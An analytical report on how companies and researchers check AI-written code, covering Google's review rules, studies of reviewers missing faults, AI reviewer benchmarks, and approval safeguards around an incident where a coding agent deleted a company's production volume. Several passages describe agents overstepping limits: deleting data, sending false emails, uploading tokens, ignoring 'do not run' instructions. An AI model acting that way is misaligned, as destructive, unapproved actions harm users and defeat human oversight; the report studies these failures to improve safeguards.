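Google's published process requires a second person to review code. Google Cloud describes the process from design to release, and its teams share much of it with the rest of the company. For a major change, senior experts have to approve a design document before anyone starts on the code. The author then writes the code and its tests, and a larger set of automatic tests runs before a human reviewer sees the change.

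The reviewer reads the change with the test results attached. Each folder in Google's codebase has designated reviewers, often called owners, who must also approve the change. Reviewers approve with "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". If the author then alters the code substantially, the approval lapses and the change needs another review. The tests run once more before the merge.

Google's book on its engineering practices, hosted by Abseil, lists three approvals for a code change. One comes from an engineer who checks that the change does what its author claims, and another from an owner of that part of the code. The third, called "readability", comes from someone who has qualified as an expert in the programming language. An author who is also an owner implicitly gives the owner's approval, and an author who has earned readability doesn't need someone else's. An experienced engineer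 working on familiar code may therefore need approval from only one other person.

Google uses an automated check to make sure its engineers follow these rules. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the check, which runs just before software starts on the company's servers. By default, the software has to come from the main codebase, where a second engineer must approve changes, and its settings have to go through the same review.

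Services without access to sensitive data can have looser rules. In an emergency, an engineer can bypass the check by giving a reason, and the central security team receives a notification. Google also accepts that human review before release doesn't suit some machine learning code and data analysis, and says only that it has "alternative controls" for these.

Google Cloud then releases the change in waves, which typically takes a week. A few copies of the service run the new version first, while software compares them with copies still running the old one. If the new copies do worse, the release stops or is reversed. No new wave starts at night or at the weekend. This process limits the harm from a fault that makes pages crash, but it would help less with the tennis club's script, which could delete every recent booking the first time it ran anywhere with access to the shared database.

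### AI-written code in Google's migrations

Two 2025 papers by Google engineers describe AI-written code going through this process. Both concern migrations, which are repetitive changes across a large codebase, such as replacing an outdated library. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) says that people review the AI's code "the same way as any other code" and add any missing tests.

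Google had stored the numbers that identify users, advertising campaigns and so on in a format that can't go above 2,147,483,647, and it was going to run out of numbers. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes one migration in which three developers spent twelve months moving 39 kinds of identifier to a larger format with the help of a Gemini model.

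The model made three attempts at each file. Automatic checks threw out an attempt if it changed only the spacing, didn't compile or failed the tests. The system also asked the model whether the change was necessary, and discarded it if the answer was no. One of the three developers then looked through the remaining changes, corrected them where needed and sent them to the owners of the code for a final decision. 306 reviewers from 149 teams took part. So at least two people were supposed to look at each of these changes, the developer who ran the model and someone who knew the code.

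| How people and the model shared the 595 changes | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote everything | 214 | 36% |
| The model wrote a version and people edited it | 229 | 38% |
| People wrote everything | 152 | 26% |

The model wrote 69% of the edited characters. The project's AI share could therefore be given as 36%, 69% or 74%, depending on whether one counts changes written entirely by AI, characters written by AI, or changes where AI wrote the first version.

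People edited just over half of the changes that the model had begun, so they did more than click "approve". But Ziftci and colleagues don't separate the developers' own corrections from those the owners requested, or report how many changes the owners rejected, so the study provides little evidence of what the second reader added. The estimate that the system halved the total time comes from the three developers, whose feedback had also helped improve the system.

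Nikolov and colleagues reported that AI wrote 80% of this kind of migration. They found that in most cases a person still had to undo a wrong or unnecessary change the model had made. They relied on human review to protect code quality, and wrote that any long-term effect "remains to be seen".

In another migration, which updated old test files, engineers committed about 87% of the model's code unchanged. That could mean the code was good, the reviewers were in a hurry, or both. The project covered 5,359 files and more than 149,000 lines in three months, and review was the slowest part. Google limited how much code the model produced each week to avoid overwhelming the reviewers.

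This is roughly 2,300 lines per working day, spread over all the teams that owned the tests. On Lopopolo's team, a single engineer merged about that much a day. Both groups were short of human attention, but Google slowed its model down to suit the reviewers, while Lopopolo's team made human review optional. This may be partly because Google was changing mature systems that many teams shared, while OpenAI's engineers were building a new product for colleagues.

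### Who counts as the approving engineer

Pichai's wording about how engineers approve AI-generated code has changed. In 2024 he said that they "reviewed and accepted" it, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, which took this to mean that no such code reached production without human review. The version that Kanchwala reported in April 2026 says only "approved". The word "reviewed" may have been omitted just for brevity, and nothing Google has published suggests that the company dropped the review requirement.

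An engineer can also approve AI-written code before anyone reviews it, because accepting an autocomplete suggestion is a kind of approval and takes one keystroke. Nikolov and colleagues report that Google's engineers accepted 38% of the AI's suggestions, and that accepted suggestions made up 67% of all the characters engineers typed or accepted. If Pichai's 75% includes code accepted this way, his sentence would be true even if no second person had read the code, although Google's rules would still require a second reader.

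Google requires approval from an engineer other than the author, so when an agent writes the code, the rule's effect depends on who counts as the author. If it is the engineer who wrote the prompt, someone else has to approve the change. If it is the agent, the engineer who wrote the prompt could approve it, and nobody else would have to see the code. The May 2024 document on deployment doesn't mention this possibility.

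The migration papers point to the stricter reading, since the developers who ran the model checked its work before sending it to the owners. So do the rules of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's policy on AI-written code requires the human author to understand all of it before asking for a review. Two committers (developers with permission to merge code) must vouch for each change, and an author who is a committer counts as one of them. The engineer who prompted the AI can therefore count as one of the two human reviewers, but someone else must be the other. Chromium's *Code Reviews* also requires a review by an owner of each folder that the change touches.

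Chromium's policy also penalizes people who send in code they don't understand. They risk losing their committer status, and the project may ban them if they do it again after a warning. When a person comments on an agent's change, the agent's operator has to answer personally. But this is a policy for a public project with many outside contributors. It refers Google's own employees to additional requirements on an internal page, so Google may have settled the question of authorship in a document that outsiders can't see.

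Google's public guide to code review is unlikely to settle how the company checks AI-written code. According to a copy on Slab, code counts as reviewed if the author wrote it with somebody qualified to review it. This rule was about two people working at one keyboard, so an engineer can't fairly apply it to code written with an agent. According to gu-log (2026), Google made the guide's public repository read-only on 21 November 2025. Under the guide, reviewers should also favour approving a change once it clearly improves the codebase, even if it is imperfect, so approval never meant that a reviewer thought the code was free of faults.

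### More AI ahead of Google's reviewers

DX's *Using AI to encourage best practices in the code review process* describes an early Google tool that pointed out breaches of good practice and suggested fixes. A later system, Sashiko, reviews proposed changes to the Linux operating system. Google's engineers used it internally before releasing it in March 2026, according to Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026).

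In security work, agents now do most of the steps before a person reviews the result. *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Betz and Shah, 2026) describes how one agent reproduces a weakness, another writes a fix, and another compiles the result and runs the tests. Only fixes that pass go to a human reviewer. Betz and Shah say that simpler AI scanning was right less than 7% of the time. Without such filtering, a person sorting through the alarms would soon stop taking them seriously.

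Betz and Shah also mention a system that compares live services with Google's security standards and automatically starts an agent to fix any departure from them. They don't say whether a person approves the fix. If the agent changes the live service directly, code review before merging wouldn't cover that change.

The team in Google's Office of the CTO whose developers had begun to approve small pull requests by reflex also had trouble with large ones. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, recalls one that was too big for any single reviewer to understand. The team tried to split it up, but the pieces depended on one another and waited for reviewers in different time zones. By the end of the week, the main branch was broken.

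The team now allows a "conditional" LGTM, in which the reviewer approves a change provided it passes the tests. This saves a wait of up to 12 hours. It shouldn't weaken the review if the tests pass first time, but if the author has to rewrite part of the code to make them pass, the final code will differ from what the reviewer approved. Google Cloud's general rule requires a new review after a substantial rewrite, but Boonstra doesn't say whether the team applies that rule here.

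Each pull request also comes with an AI-generated guide that lists what changed, what might break and how risky the change is. This should help a reviewer find the important parts of a long change. But a reviewer in a hurry may read only the guide, which will leave out any fault the model didn't detect. Boonstra describes one team's experience on a blog that promotes Google's AI products, but is unusually frank about what went wrong.

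Boonstra asked an agent to create a button and left the agent in a mode that approved every action automatically. The agent clicked the new button to test it, connected to an old email program that had no safeguards, and sent false messages to fifty colleagues. No code review would have prevented this accident. Boonstra's remedy was a permission check before the agent uses any tool.

### What the two companies leave unsaid

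Google has published a rule about who must approve a change and a mechanism that enforces it, while OpenAI has published a principle about who is responsible for a change and figures on the AI that reviews it. It remains unclear whether most teams at OpenAI require a person to approve each pull request, which would make Lopopolo's team a rare exception. It is also unclear how carefully the second engineer at Google reads each change. Google's best figures come from migrations, where the task is narrow and the same change recurs thousands of times, so they don't measure how well engineers check the 75% of all new code that Pichai was talking about.

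Neither company has published how long its engineers spend on an AI-written change or how often they reject one. Trębacz and colleagues come closest to reporting results. They say fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI later needed bug fixes, but they give no number and don't separate the AI reviewer's effect from that of the people who read the same code.

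## What studies show about human review of AI-written code

Researchers have timed people checking AI-written code, tracked their eye movements and counted the faults they miss. Hardly any of these studies compare reviewed code with similar unreviewed code, so they show more about where review fails than about how much harm it prevents.

### Planted faults in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each build six small Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent before handing it over. They fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%.

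In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero. In five attempts, participants produced a result that exposed the fault but didn't recognise what it meant.

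People who missed the fault were nearly as confident as those who fixed it. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had spotted the fault. They took about 11 minutes when they spotted it and under 6 when they missed it.

Participants seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in that second group, so the evidence is weak, though this pattern would help explain why reviewers relax with an agent that is usually right.

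A professional team might do better than 39%. Only seven of the 36 called themselves advanced Python programmers, and those seven fixed 57% of the hidden faults. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, so the overall figure depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted. The experiment had no comparison group checking human-written code, so it doesn't show that people are worse at checking an agent's work than a colleague's.

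Programmers also struggle to judge the assertions that AI can write to help reviewers, which state what should be true at a given point in a program. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, about the same as chance, and were similarly confident about both. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit, which is discouraging for teams that hope AI-written summaries will make review easier.

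Security flaws may be even harder to notice, because code can do everything the user asked for and still be unsafe. In the 14 coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security problems that nobody had mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code took a user's identity from the submitted data, so anyone could edit someone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were more security concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

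### Whether an AI label makes reviewers more careful

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed. The researchers added faults and labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so any difference in behaviour came from the label and not from the code.

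Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% (about 15 seconds) for a complex passage, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading rather than skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time without being more thorough, although many said they had been. That conclusion may be too harsh, since someone who looks at a difficult line for longer could be thinking harder about it. The researchers didn't measure how many faults people found, which would have helped settle this.

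Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, in which 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. Each piece came with a note giving the author's job level and whether the author had used AI, both of which the researchers assigned at random. The engineers rated the code and its author about the same whether or not the note mentioned AI.

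Earlier experiments had found that reviewers penalized the use of AI. At a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, but the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, whereas nearly 98% of the Microsoft engineers used it to write code. In another experiment, reviewers more often rejected patches that they believed a machine had written entirely, while the note at Microsoft named a human author who had used AI as a tool. Butler and colleagues consider both differences plausible explanations for why their results differed. Some of their engineers may also have overlooked the note.

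Engineers gave the same code higher marks for quality, readability and security when the note named a principal engineer as the author than when it named a junior one. The effect didn't detectably change when the note also mentioned AI. A senior engineer who submits an agent's code may therefore get a gentler review than a junior one would.

Butler and colleagues measured opinions of the code, not how many faults reviewers caught. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but some engineers left no comments even on those, which suggests how shallow a review can be. Partway through the study, the researchers began requiring at least one comment per review.

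### A day's reading on Lopopolo's team

The engineers on Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, who don't have to read the code their agents write, would need most of a working day to do so. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recorded developers for more than 50 hours as they completed 72 reviews of small programs. The programs averaged about 250 lines, so the developers covered roughly 360 lines an hour, including the time they took to write comments. At that speed, reading the 2,300 or so lines that each engineer on Lopopolo's team merged per day would take:

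2,300 lines ÷ 360 lines an hour ≈ 6.5 hours

At a more cautious 200 lines an hour, the reading would take almost 12 hours. These figures assume only one person reads each change. If the engineer who prompted the agent and a colleague both read every line, each person's daily reading would double to 13 hours even at the faster speed.

The estimate is rough. It leaves out lines that the agents wrote and later replaced, but it includes documentation and settings, which people may read faster than code. Tufano and colleagues also chose programs that any experienced developer could understand without special knowledge. A change to a large product may make sense only to someone who knows the rest of it. Even if the true figure were half the estimate, engineers would spend more than three hours a day reading.

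### Agents' pull requests in public projects

Much of the research on real projects uses AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Researchers often use a subset, which *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes as 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects. Each project has at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Codex opened about 65% of the pull requests in this subset, and Claude Code just over 1%.

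Papers based on this collection report different acceptance rates. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which covers projects with at least 500 stars, maintainers merged 61% of 11,048 pull requests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a rate of 68% for GitHub Copilot, counting only pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers had rejected 46% of 3,225 bug fixes, but left out Codex, the agent with the most pull requests. Each paper selected different agents, tasks and projects, so none of these figures is a general acceptance rate for AI-written code.

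A rejection also doesn't mean that a reviewer found a fault. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two studies of why agents' pull requests fail. In one, most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, from duplicates, and from failed builds or tests. In the other, the main reason was code that didn't work properly, but that study classified only rejected pull requests with review comments, and most rejected pull requests had no comments on specific lines. The paper also reports that maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, which could reflect worse code, less patience with agents, or less effort by whoever submitted the work.

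Accepting a pull request may also involve little human attention. In the sample with the 61% merge rate, 1,249 of the 11,048 pull requests, about 11%, received no human comment before somebody merged or rejected them. The Copilot pull requests date from an 11-week period starting in May 2025, so these figures mostly describe agents that are now well out of date.

*SWE-chat* (2026) examines records of people working with agents, including what happens before anyone opens a pull request. It found that only about 60% of the code agents wrote survived into commits, the saved versions of a project. Users presumably discarded some of the rest because they caught faults in it, though they may also have changed their minds about what they wanted. In 41% of cases, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. The paper also reports that agent-written code introduced more security vulnerabilities,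 and that people usually caught errors only when they actively inspected the output.

### Review inside one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed across a software company as agents took over writing the code, which data from public projects rarely show. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company was close to that goal in April 2026, when about 90% of its pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

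| How the company checked its pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By the end of the study period, nearly a third of pull requests had no human review. The number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment, so He and colleagues can't tell how much of this was rubber-stamping.

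The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. This is some of the best evidence that a company can reduce human review without a collapse in code quality. But these measures don't capture outages, security flaws or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. For example, losing a database once in two years would hardly change the share of a company's pull requests that undo earlier changes.

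In a comparison by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites records of more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per pull request rose 91% in teams that used a lot of AI. The 91% figure describes whole teams, so it probably also includes the effect of longer pull requests and overloaded reviewers, which the first comparison largely removes.

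Reviewers seem to discuss AI-written code more than human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of messages about it. A study by He and colleagues found about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of revision. The two results are compatible if reviewers ask more questions about code whose author can't always explain it, but don't request more changes.

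In public AI research projects, people now write roughly half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, on both AI-written and other pull requests, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with it. For "fleet operators", the contributors who relied most on agents, the share fell below 30%.

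### What developers report

Surveys can cover checks that leave no record, such as reading code before submitting it. In the Sonar survey that put AI's share of code at 42%, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% said they always verified it before committing it. In the same survey, 38% found AI code harder to review than a colleague's.

Sonar sells a tool for checking code, so it gains if developers worry about this. It also reports in its summary that users of its product were 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-written code, but those users may work at more careful companies. The 48% is also self-reported, and participants in Khojah and colleagues' study described more thorough reviews than their eye movements suggested. Google's 2025 DORA report, a study of software teams, put the adoption of AI tools at 90%, as He and colleagues note,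 but that figure doesn't measure how people check the results.

### When the tests pass and the experts disagree

Automatic tests are the most common alternative to reading code, but an agent can pass them with code that a project's maintainers would reject. Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models released in 2024 and 2025. Most had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions.

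That adjustment was needed because the maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted in the past. They objected to the AI-written changes for poor style, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the original problem. The models had a single attempt each, whereas a human contributor could have responded to the objections and tried again. Newer models might also do better.

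Stricter tests reject far fewer changes than the maintainers did. Shen and colleagues found that a strengthened set of tests failed 18.6% of 14,446 AI-written solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The gap is unsurprising because tests check only what a program does, while a maintainer may also reject working code that will be hard to read or change later.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents have become good enough to replace mandatory human inspection. Part of its evidence is that the share of SWE-bench problems solved rose from 1.7% in early tests to more than 70% by late 2025. But the maintainers' verdicts show that an expert may still reject code that solves a problem on such a test. The maintainers' inconsistency gives the argument some support, because they turned down almost a third of the changes their own projects had once approved, so human approval isn't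 a very precise standard either.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. The reviewers weren't told there was a bug. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its five most important comments 71.9% of the time and cost about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, the model from earlier in 2026 that PocketOS was using, did so 47.7% of the time.

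Yang and colleagues built their test so that half its bugs were ones the original reviewers had caught before merging and half were ones they had missed. Their 50% figure for human reviewers therefore comes from the test's design and doesn't measure how well people review. Claude Opus 5 found about 80% of the bugs the reviewers had caught and 64% of the ones they had missed. The 64% is perhaps the most useful result, since a second reviewer is valuable mainly for finding what the first one misses.

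The AI reviewers did worse on long changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on bugs that a reader couldn't recognise from the changed lines alone. Their results fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two very large private codebases, where reviewers more often needed to know how the rest of the system worked. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs. The AI reviewers spent most of their effort reading and searching, and seldom ran the code. Some also accepted misleading descriptions in the pull request.

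*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports a much lower rate. Even the strongest AI reviewers found only about a third of known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The choice of bugs probably explains part of the difference. *CR-Bench-v2* traces reported problems back to the pull requests that introduced them, so its bugs are more like the ones human reviewers missed in Yang and colleagues' test. Claude Opus 4.6 also found only 36% of the bugs in that harder half of the test. Differences between models could therefore explain much of the remaining difference.

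In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested how well AI reviewers decide whether a change should go ahead, which neither of the tests above measured. They gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes to Django, a Python framework for building websites. All the changes had passed their original tests, but 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort, and even the strictest combination of model and effort level accepted 45% of the wrong changes. The models rejected correct changes in about 9% of their reviews of those changes.

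This result is less damning than it looks because of how "wrong" was defined. For 32 of the 55 changes, the original description of the problem may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose software puts an AI reviewer in front of every change, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate how much such reviewers miss.

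An AI reviewer may also lack the knowledge it needs. In the small experiments reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs every time, including a wrong rule for leap years. Its detection rate for bugs that only someone familiar with the business would recognise ranged from 0% to 100%. In one example, the code used the wrong method to estimate an interest or exchange rate between known values. In all five reviews, Claude flagged how the data was sorted but passed the calculation as correct.

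Some of the more negative results come from older tools. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot often missed serious vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection, where an attacker inserts commands into a database request, and mostly commented on style and spelling. AI reviewers improved so much in the first half of 2026 alone that this finding needs a new test before it is applied to current ones.

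Judging an AI reviewer by how often its comments match a person's can also underrate it. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had, but about 40% of its additional suggestions were worthwhile. It often commented on different problems than people did, which is a reason to use both kinds of reviewer.

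### People working with an AI reviewer

Yang and colleagues calculate that a person and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They add the bugs the AI found to those the original reviewers found, which assumes that the reviewers would have found the same bugs if they had seen the AI's comments. Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to doubt that assumption.

In one study, researchers asked 29 developers to review programs with planted faults, sometimes with a review by GPT-4 as a starting point. The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. Even when the researchers secretly supplied a perfect review listing every planted fault, the developers took just as long, because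 they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a better model would direct people to more serious faults. The tendency to look at the places the AI flags may be harder to fix, because it comes from the people. A team could have people review the code before seeing the AI's comments, but this would remove any chance of saving time.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that read a reviewer's comment and proposed code to address it. In a randomised trial, reviewers who saw these proposals took over 5% longer to review, probably because they also had to check the proposed code.

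Teams seem to act on many AI review comments, but the share depends on what counts as acting. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers at one company marked 73.8% of the AI comments as resolved, although pull requests took longer to close. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that projects adopted only 16.6% of the code that AI reviewers suggested, significantly less than they adopted from people. Developers can resolve a comment by fixing the problem another way or by deciding to ignore it, so the resolution rate will naturally be higher than the adoption rate.

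Developers have found ways to improve AI reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers blamed the AI's incorrect comments on knowledge the team had never written down, and 28% on code or documents outside the pull request. More than half gave the AI instructions specific to their project, and a quarter updated them with feedback from human reviewers. These improvements still depend on people who know the code well enough to notice the AI's mistakes, and such people may become scarcer as fewer people read the code.

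### Proof instead of review

A mathematical proof can show that a program has a certain property for every permitted input, while tests and reviewers can only consider examples. Another program checks each step of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Such proofs have long taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

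If AI can write such proofs cheaply, more teams could afford them. A proof might show, for example, that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size.

A proof covers only the property someone chose to state. An agent could correctly prove that the tennis club's script deletes every booking dated after 1 January 2021 and no others, but someone would still have to read the stated property and notice that the club wanted the opposite.

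## Which safeguards would have stopped the PocketOS deletion

Tests, proofs and code review would not have stopped the deletion, because the agent at PocketOS proposed no code to check. Whether other safeguards would have stopped it often depends on facts that neither Crane nor Railway has published, mainly which approval setting Cursor was using and how the agent chose the volume's identifier.

### Code review before merging

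Even strict code review would not have stopped the deletion. The agent deleted the volume by sending a request straight to Railway's API, and that request was never part of the codebase.

Cursor handles code edits and commands separately. According to a reply to Akrm_Al-Hakimi in *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode*, the agent edits files immediately, then shows the changed lines for the user to accept or reject. The "Auto-Run" setting covers terminal commands and calls to connected tools, but not these edits. A developer could therefore have checked every code edit the agent made that Friday and seen no sign of the deletion.

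The best case for review is that if PocketOS's token had been in its codebase, a reviewer might have noticed it when someone added it. Reviewers can catch passwords and tokens left in code. Many teams also describe their servers and disks in files, so removing a disk appears as a deleted line in a pull request.

Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says the token was in the codebase. Developers usually fix a token in the codebase by moving it to a settings file that stays on their own computer, where an agent can read it just as easily. Describing disks in files leaves a similar gap, because anyone who has a token with broad permissions can bypass the files and send a deletion request directly.

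Besides code review, human oversight can include deciding what an agent may access, approving its commands and checking that the backups work. The deletion is a strong argument for this broader oversight, but adding a second reviewer to every pull request would not make a company any safer from the same accident.

### Written rules for the model

PocketOS's written rules failed to prevent the deletion. A month earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described similar failures at the company. One agent deleted branches from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to an "overeager" model and says it had documented the pattern in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS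 was using.

A rule that described the agent's situation, such as "if login details don't match, stop and ask", might have helped. The second rule the agent quoted was about git. Rules like these take little effort to write, and nobody records the deletions they prevent, so one failure doesn't show that they are useless.

A rule works only if the model applies it correctly. The agent at PocketOS probably mistook production data for a test copy in staging, so an instruction never to delete production data would likely have done little to stop it.

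### Cursor's approval settings in April 2026

Command approval would have let someone stop the request by refusing one prompt. Cursor's *Terminal integration* lists three modes for versions before 3.5, including those available in April. A forum thread from that spring, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, describes the same three.

| Mode | How Cursor handled a command | What should have happened to the request |
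|---|---|---|
| Ask Every Time | Asked the user first | A prompt |
| Run in Sandbox | Ran it without asking, behind a software barrier | The request fails, then a prompt |
| Run Everything | Ran it without asking | Railway deletes the volume |

The sandbox would have let the agent find the token but not use it. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, sandboxed commands could read files anywhere on the computer, but by default could contact only a fixed list of sites. The list covers software download sites, such as GitHub and Docker, and doesn't include Railway's address. When the sandbox stopped a command, the user could skip it, run it without the sandbox, or add it to an allowlist of commands that always ran without restrictions. On Windows, the sandbox needed an extra component, and without it Cursor asked about every command.

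Either of the default modes described in Cursor's documentation should have produced an approval prompt before Railway received the request. The documentation was inconsistent about which mode was the default. *Terminal* describes commands running automatically in the sandbox, while *Agent Security* says terminal commands need the user's approval by default. *Agent Security* also tells users never to choose "Run Everything".

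Crane's post doesn't say which mode PocketOS was using. Somebody may have loosened the settings or clicked "Run", or Cursor's protection may have failed.

A developer can loosen the settings without much thought. Someone who allowlisted one harmless `curl` command might have exempted later ones too, depending on how broad the entry was. One user in the forum thread describes a Cursor notification that offered to approve everything automatically from then on, and says it was easy to mistake for an announcement and click. It appeared when people started using Composer 2, one of Cursor's own models. PocketOS was using Claude for this task, but someone there could have tried Composer earlier.

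A fault in Cursor is also possible. Crane notes that in December 2025 a Cursor employee admitted to "a critical bug" in the read-only Plan Mode. An agent had kept running commands after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Cursor's controls had failed before, but this example doesn't show that they failed at PocketOS.

### How people respond to the prompts

If the prompt did appear, an attentive person had reason to refuse it even without knowing which disk the identifier meant, because the command contained the word `volumeDelete` and nobody had asked for a deletion. But someone who, like the agent, assumed that the disk belonged to staging might have approved it.

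People approve nearly all such prompts. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. These percentages alone don't show that people are careless, because someone who reads every command closely will still approve 97% if 97 out of 100 are harmless.

An experiment described in the August article gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which they never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

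The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so a founder reviewing a command that affects his company's servers might be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, so it benefits if people seem bad at reading them. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea that prompts wear people out, and they would probably also wear out a founder who has already approved dozens of harmless commands that afternoon.

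Many people also turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. An earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people who have used the tool for roughly 750 sessions. These figures don't show how PocketOS had set up Cursor, but it would not be unusual for a company to have switched off the prompts.

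Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than beginners, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. Monitoring can work when an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but it would have helped little against a deletion that took nine seconds and that the customer couldn't undo.

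The prompts are tiresome partly because many are for trivial commands. The user who started the Composer thread had to approve commands that counted the lines in a file or printed its last few characters. Hedi_Ghediri, in *Disable permissions ask in sandbox*, complained of frequent prompts even with the sandbox on, and wanted forbidden commands to fail instead. For this deletion, that would have been safer than a prompt, because the request to Railway would have failed and nobody could have clicked "Run". But the agent would also fail at legitimate tasks that need the network.

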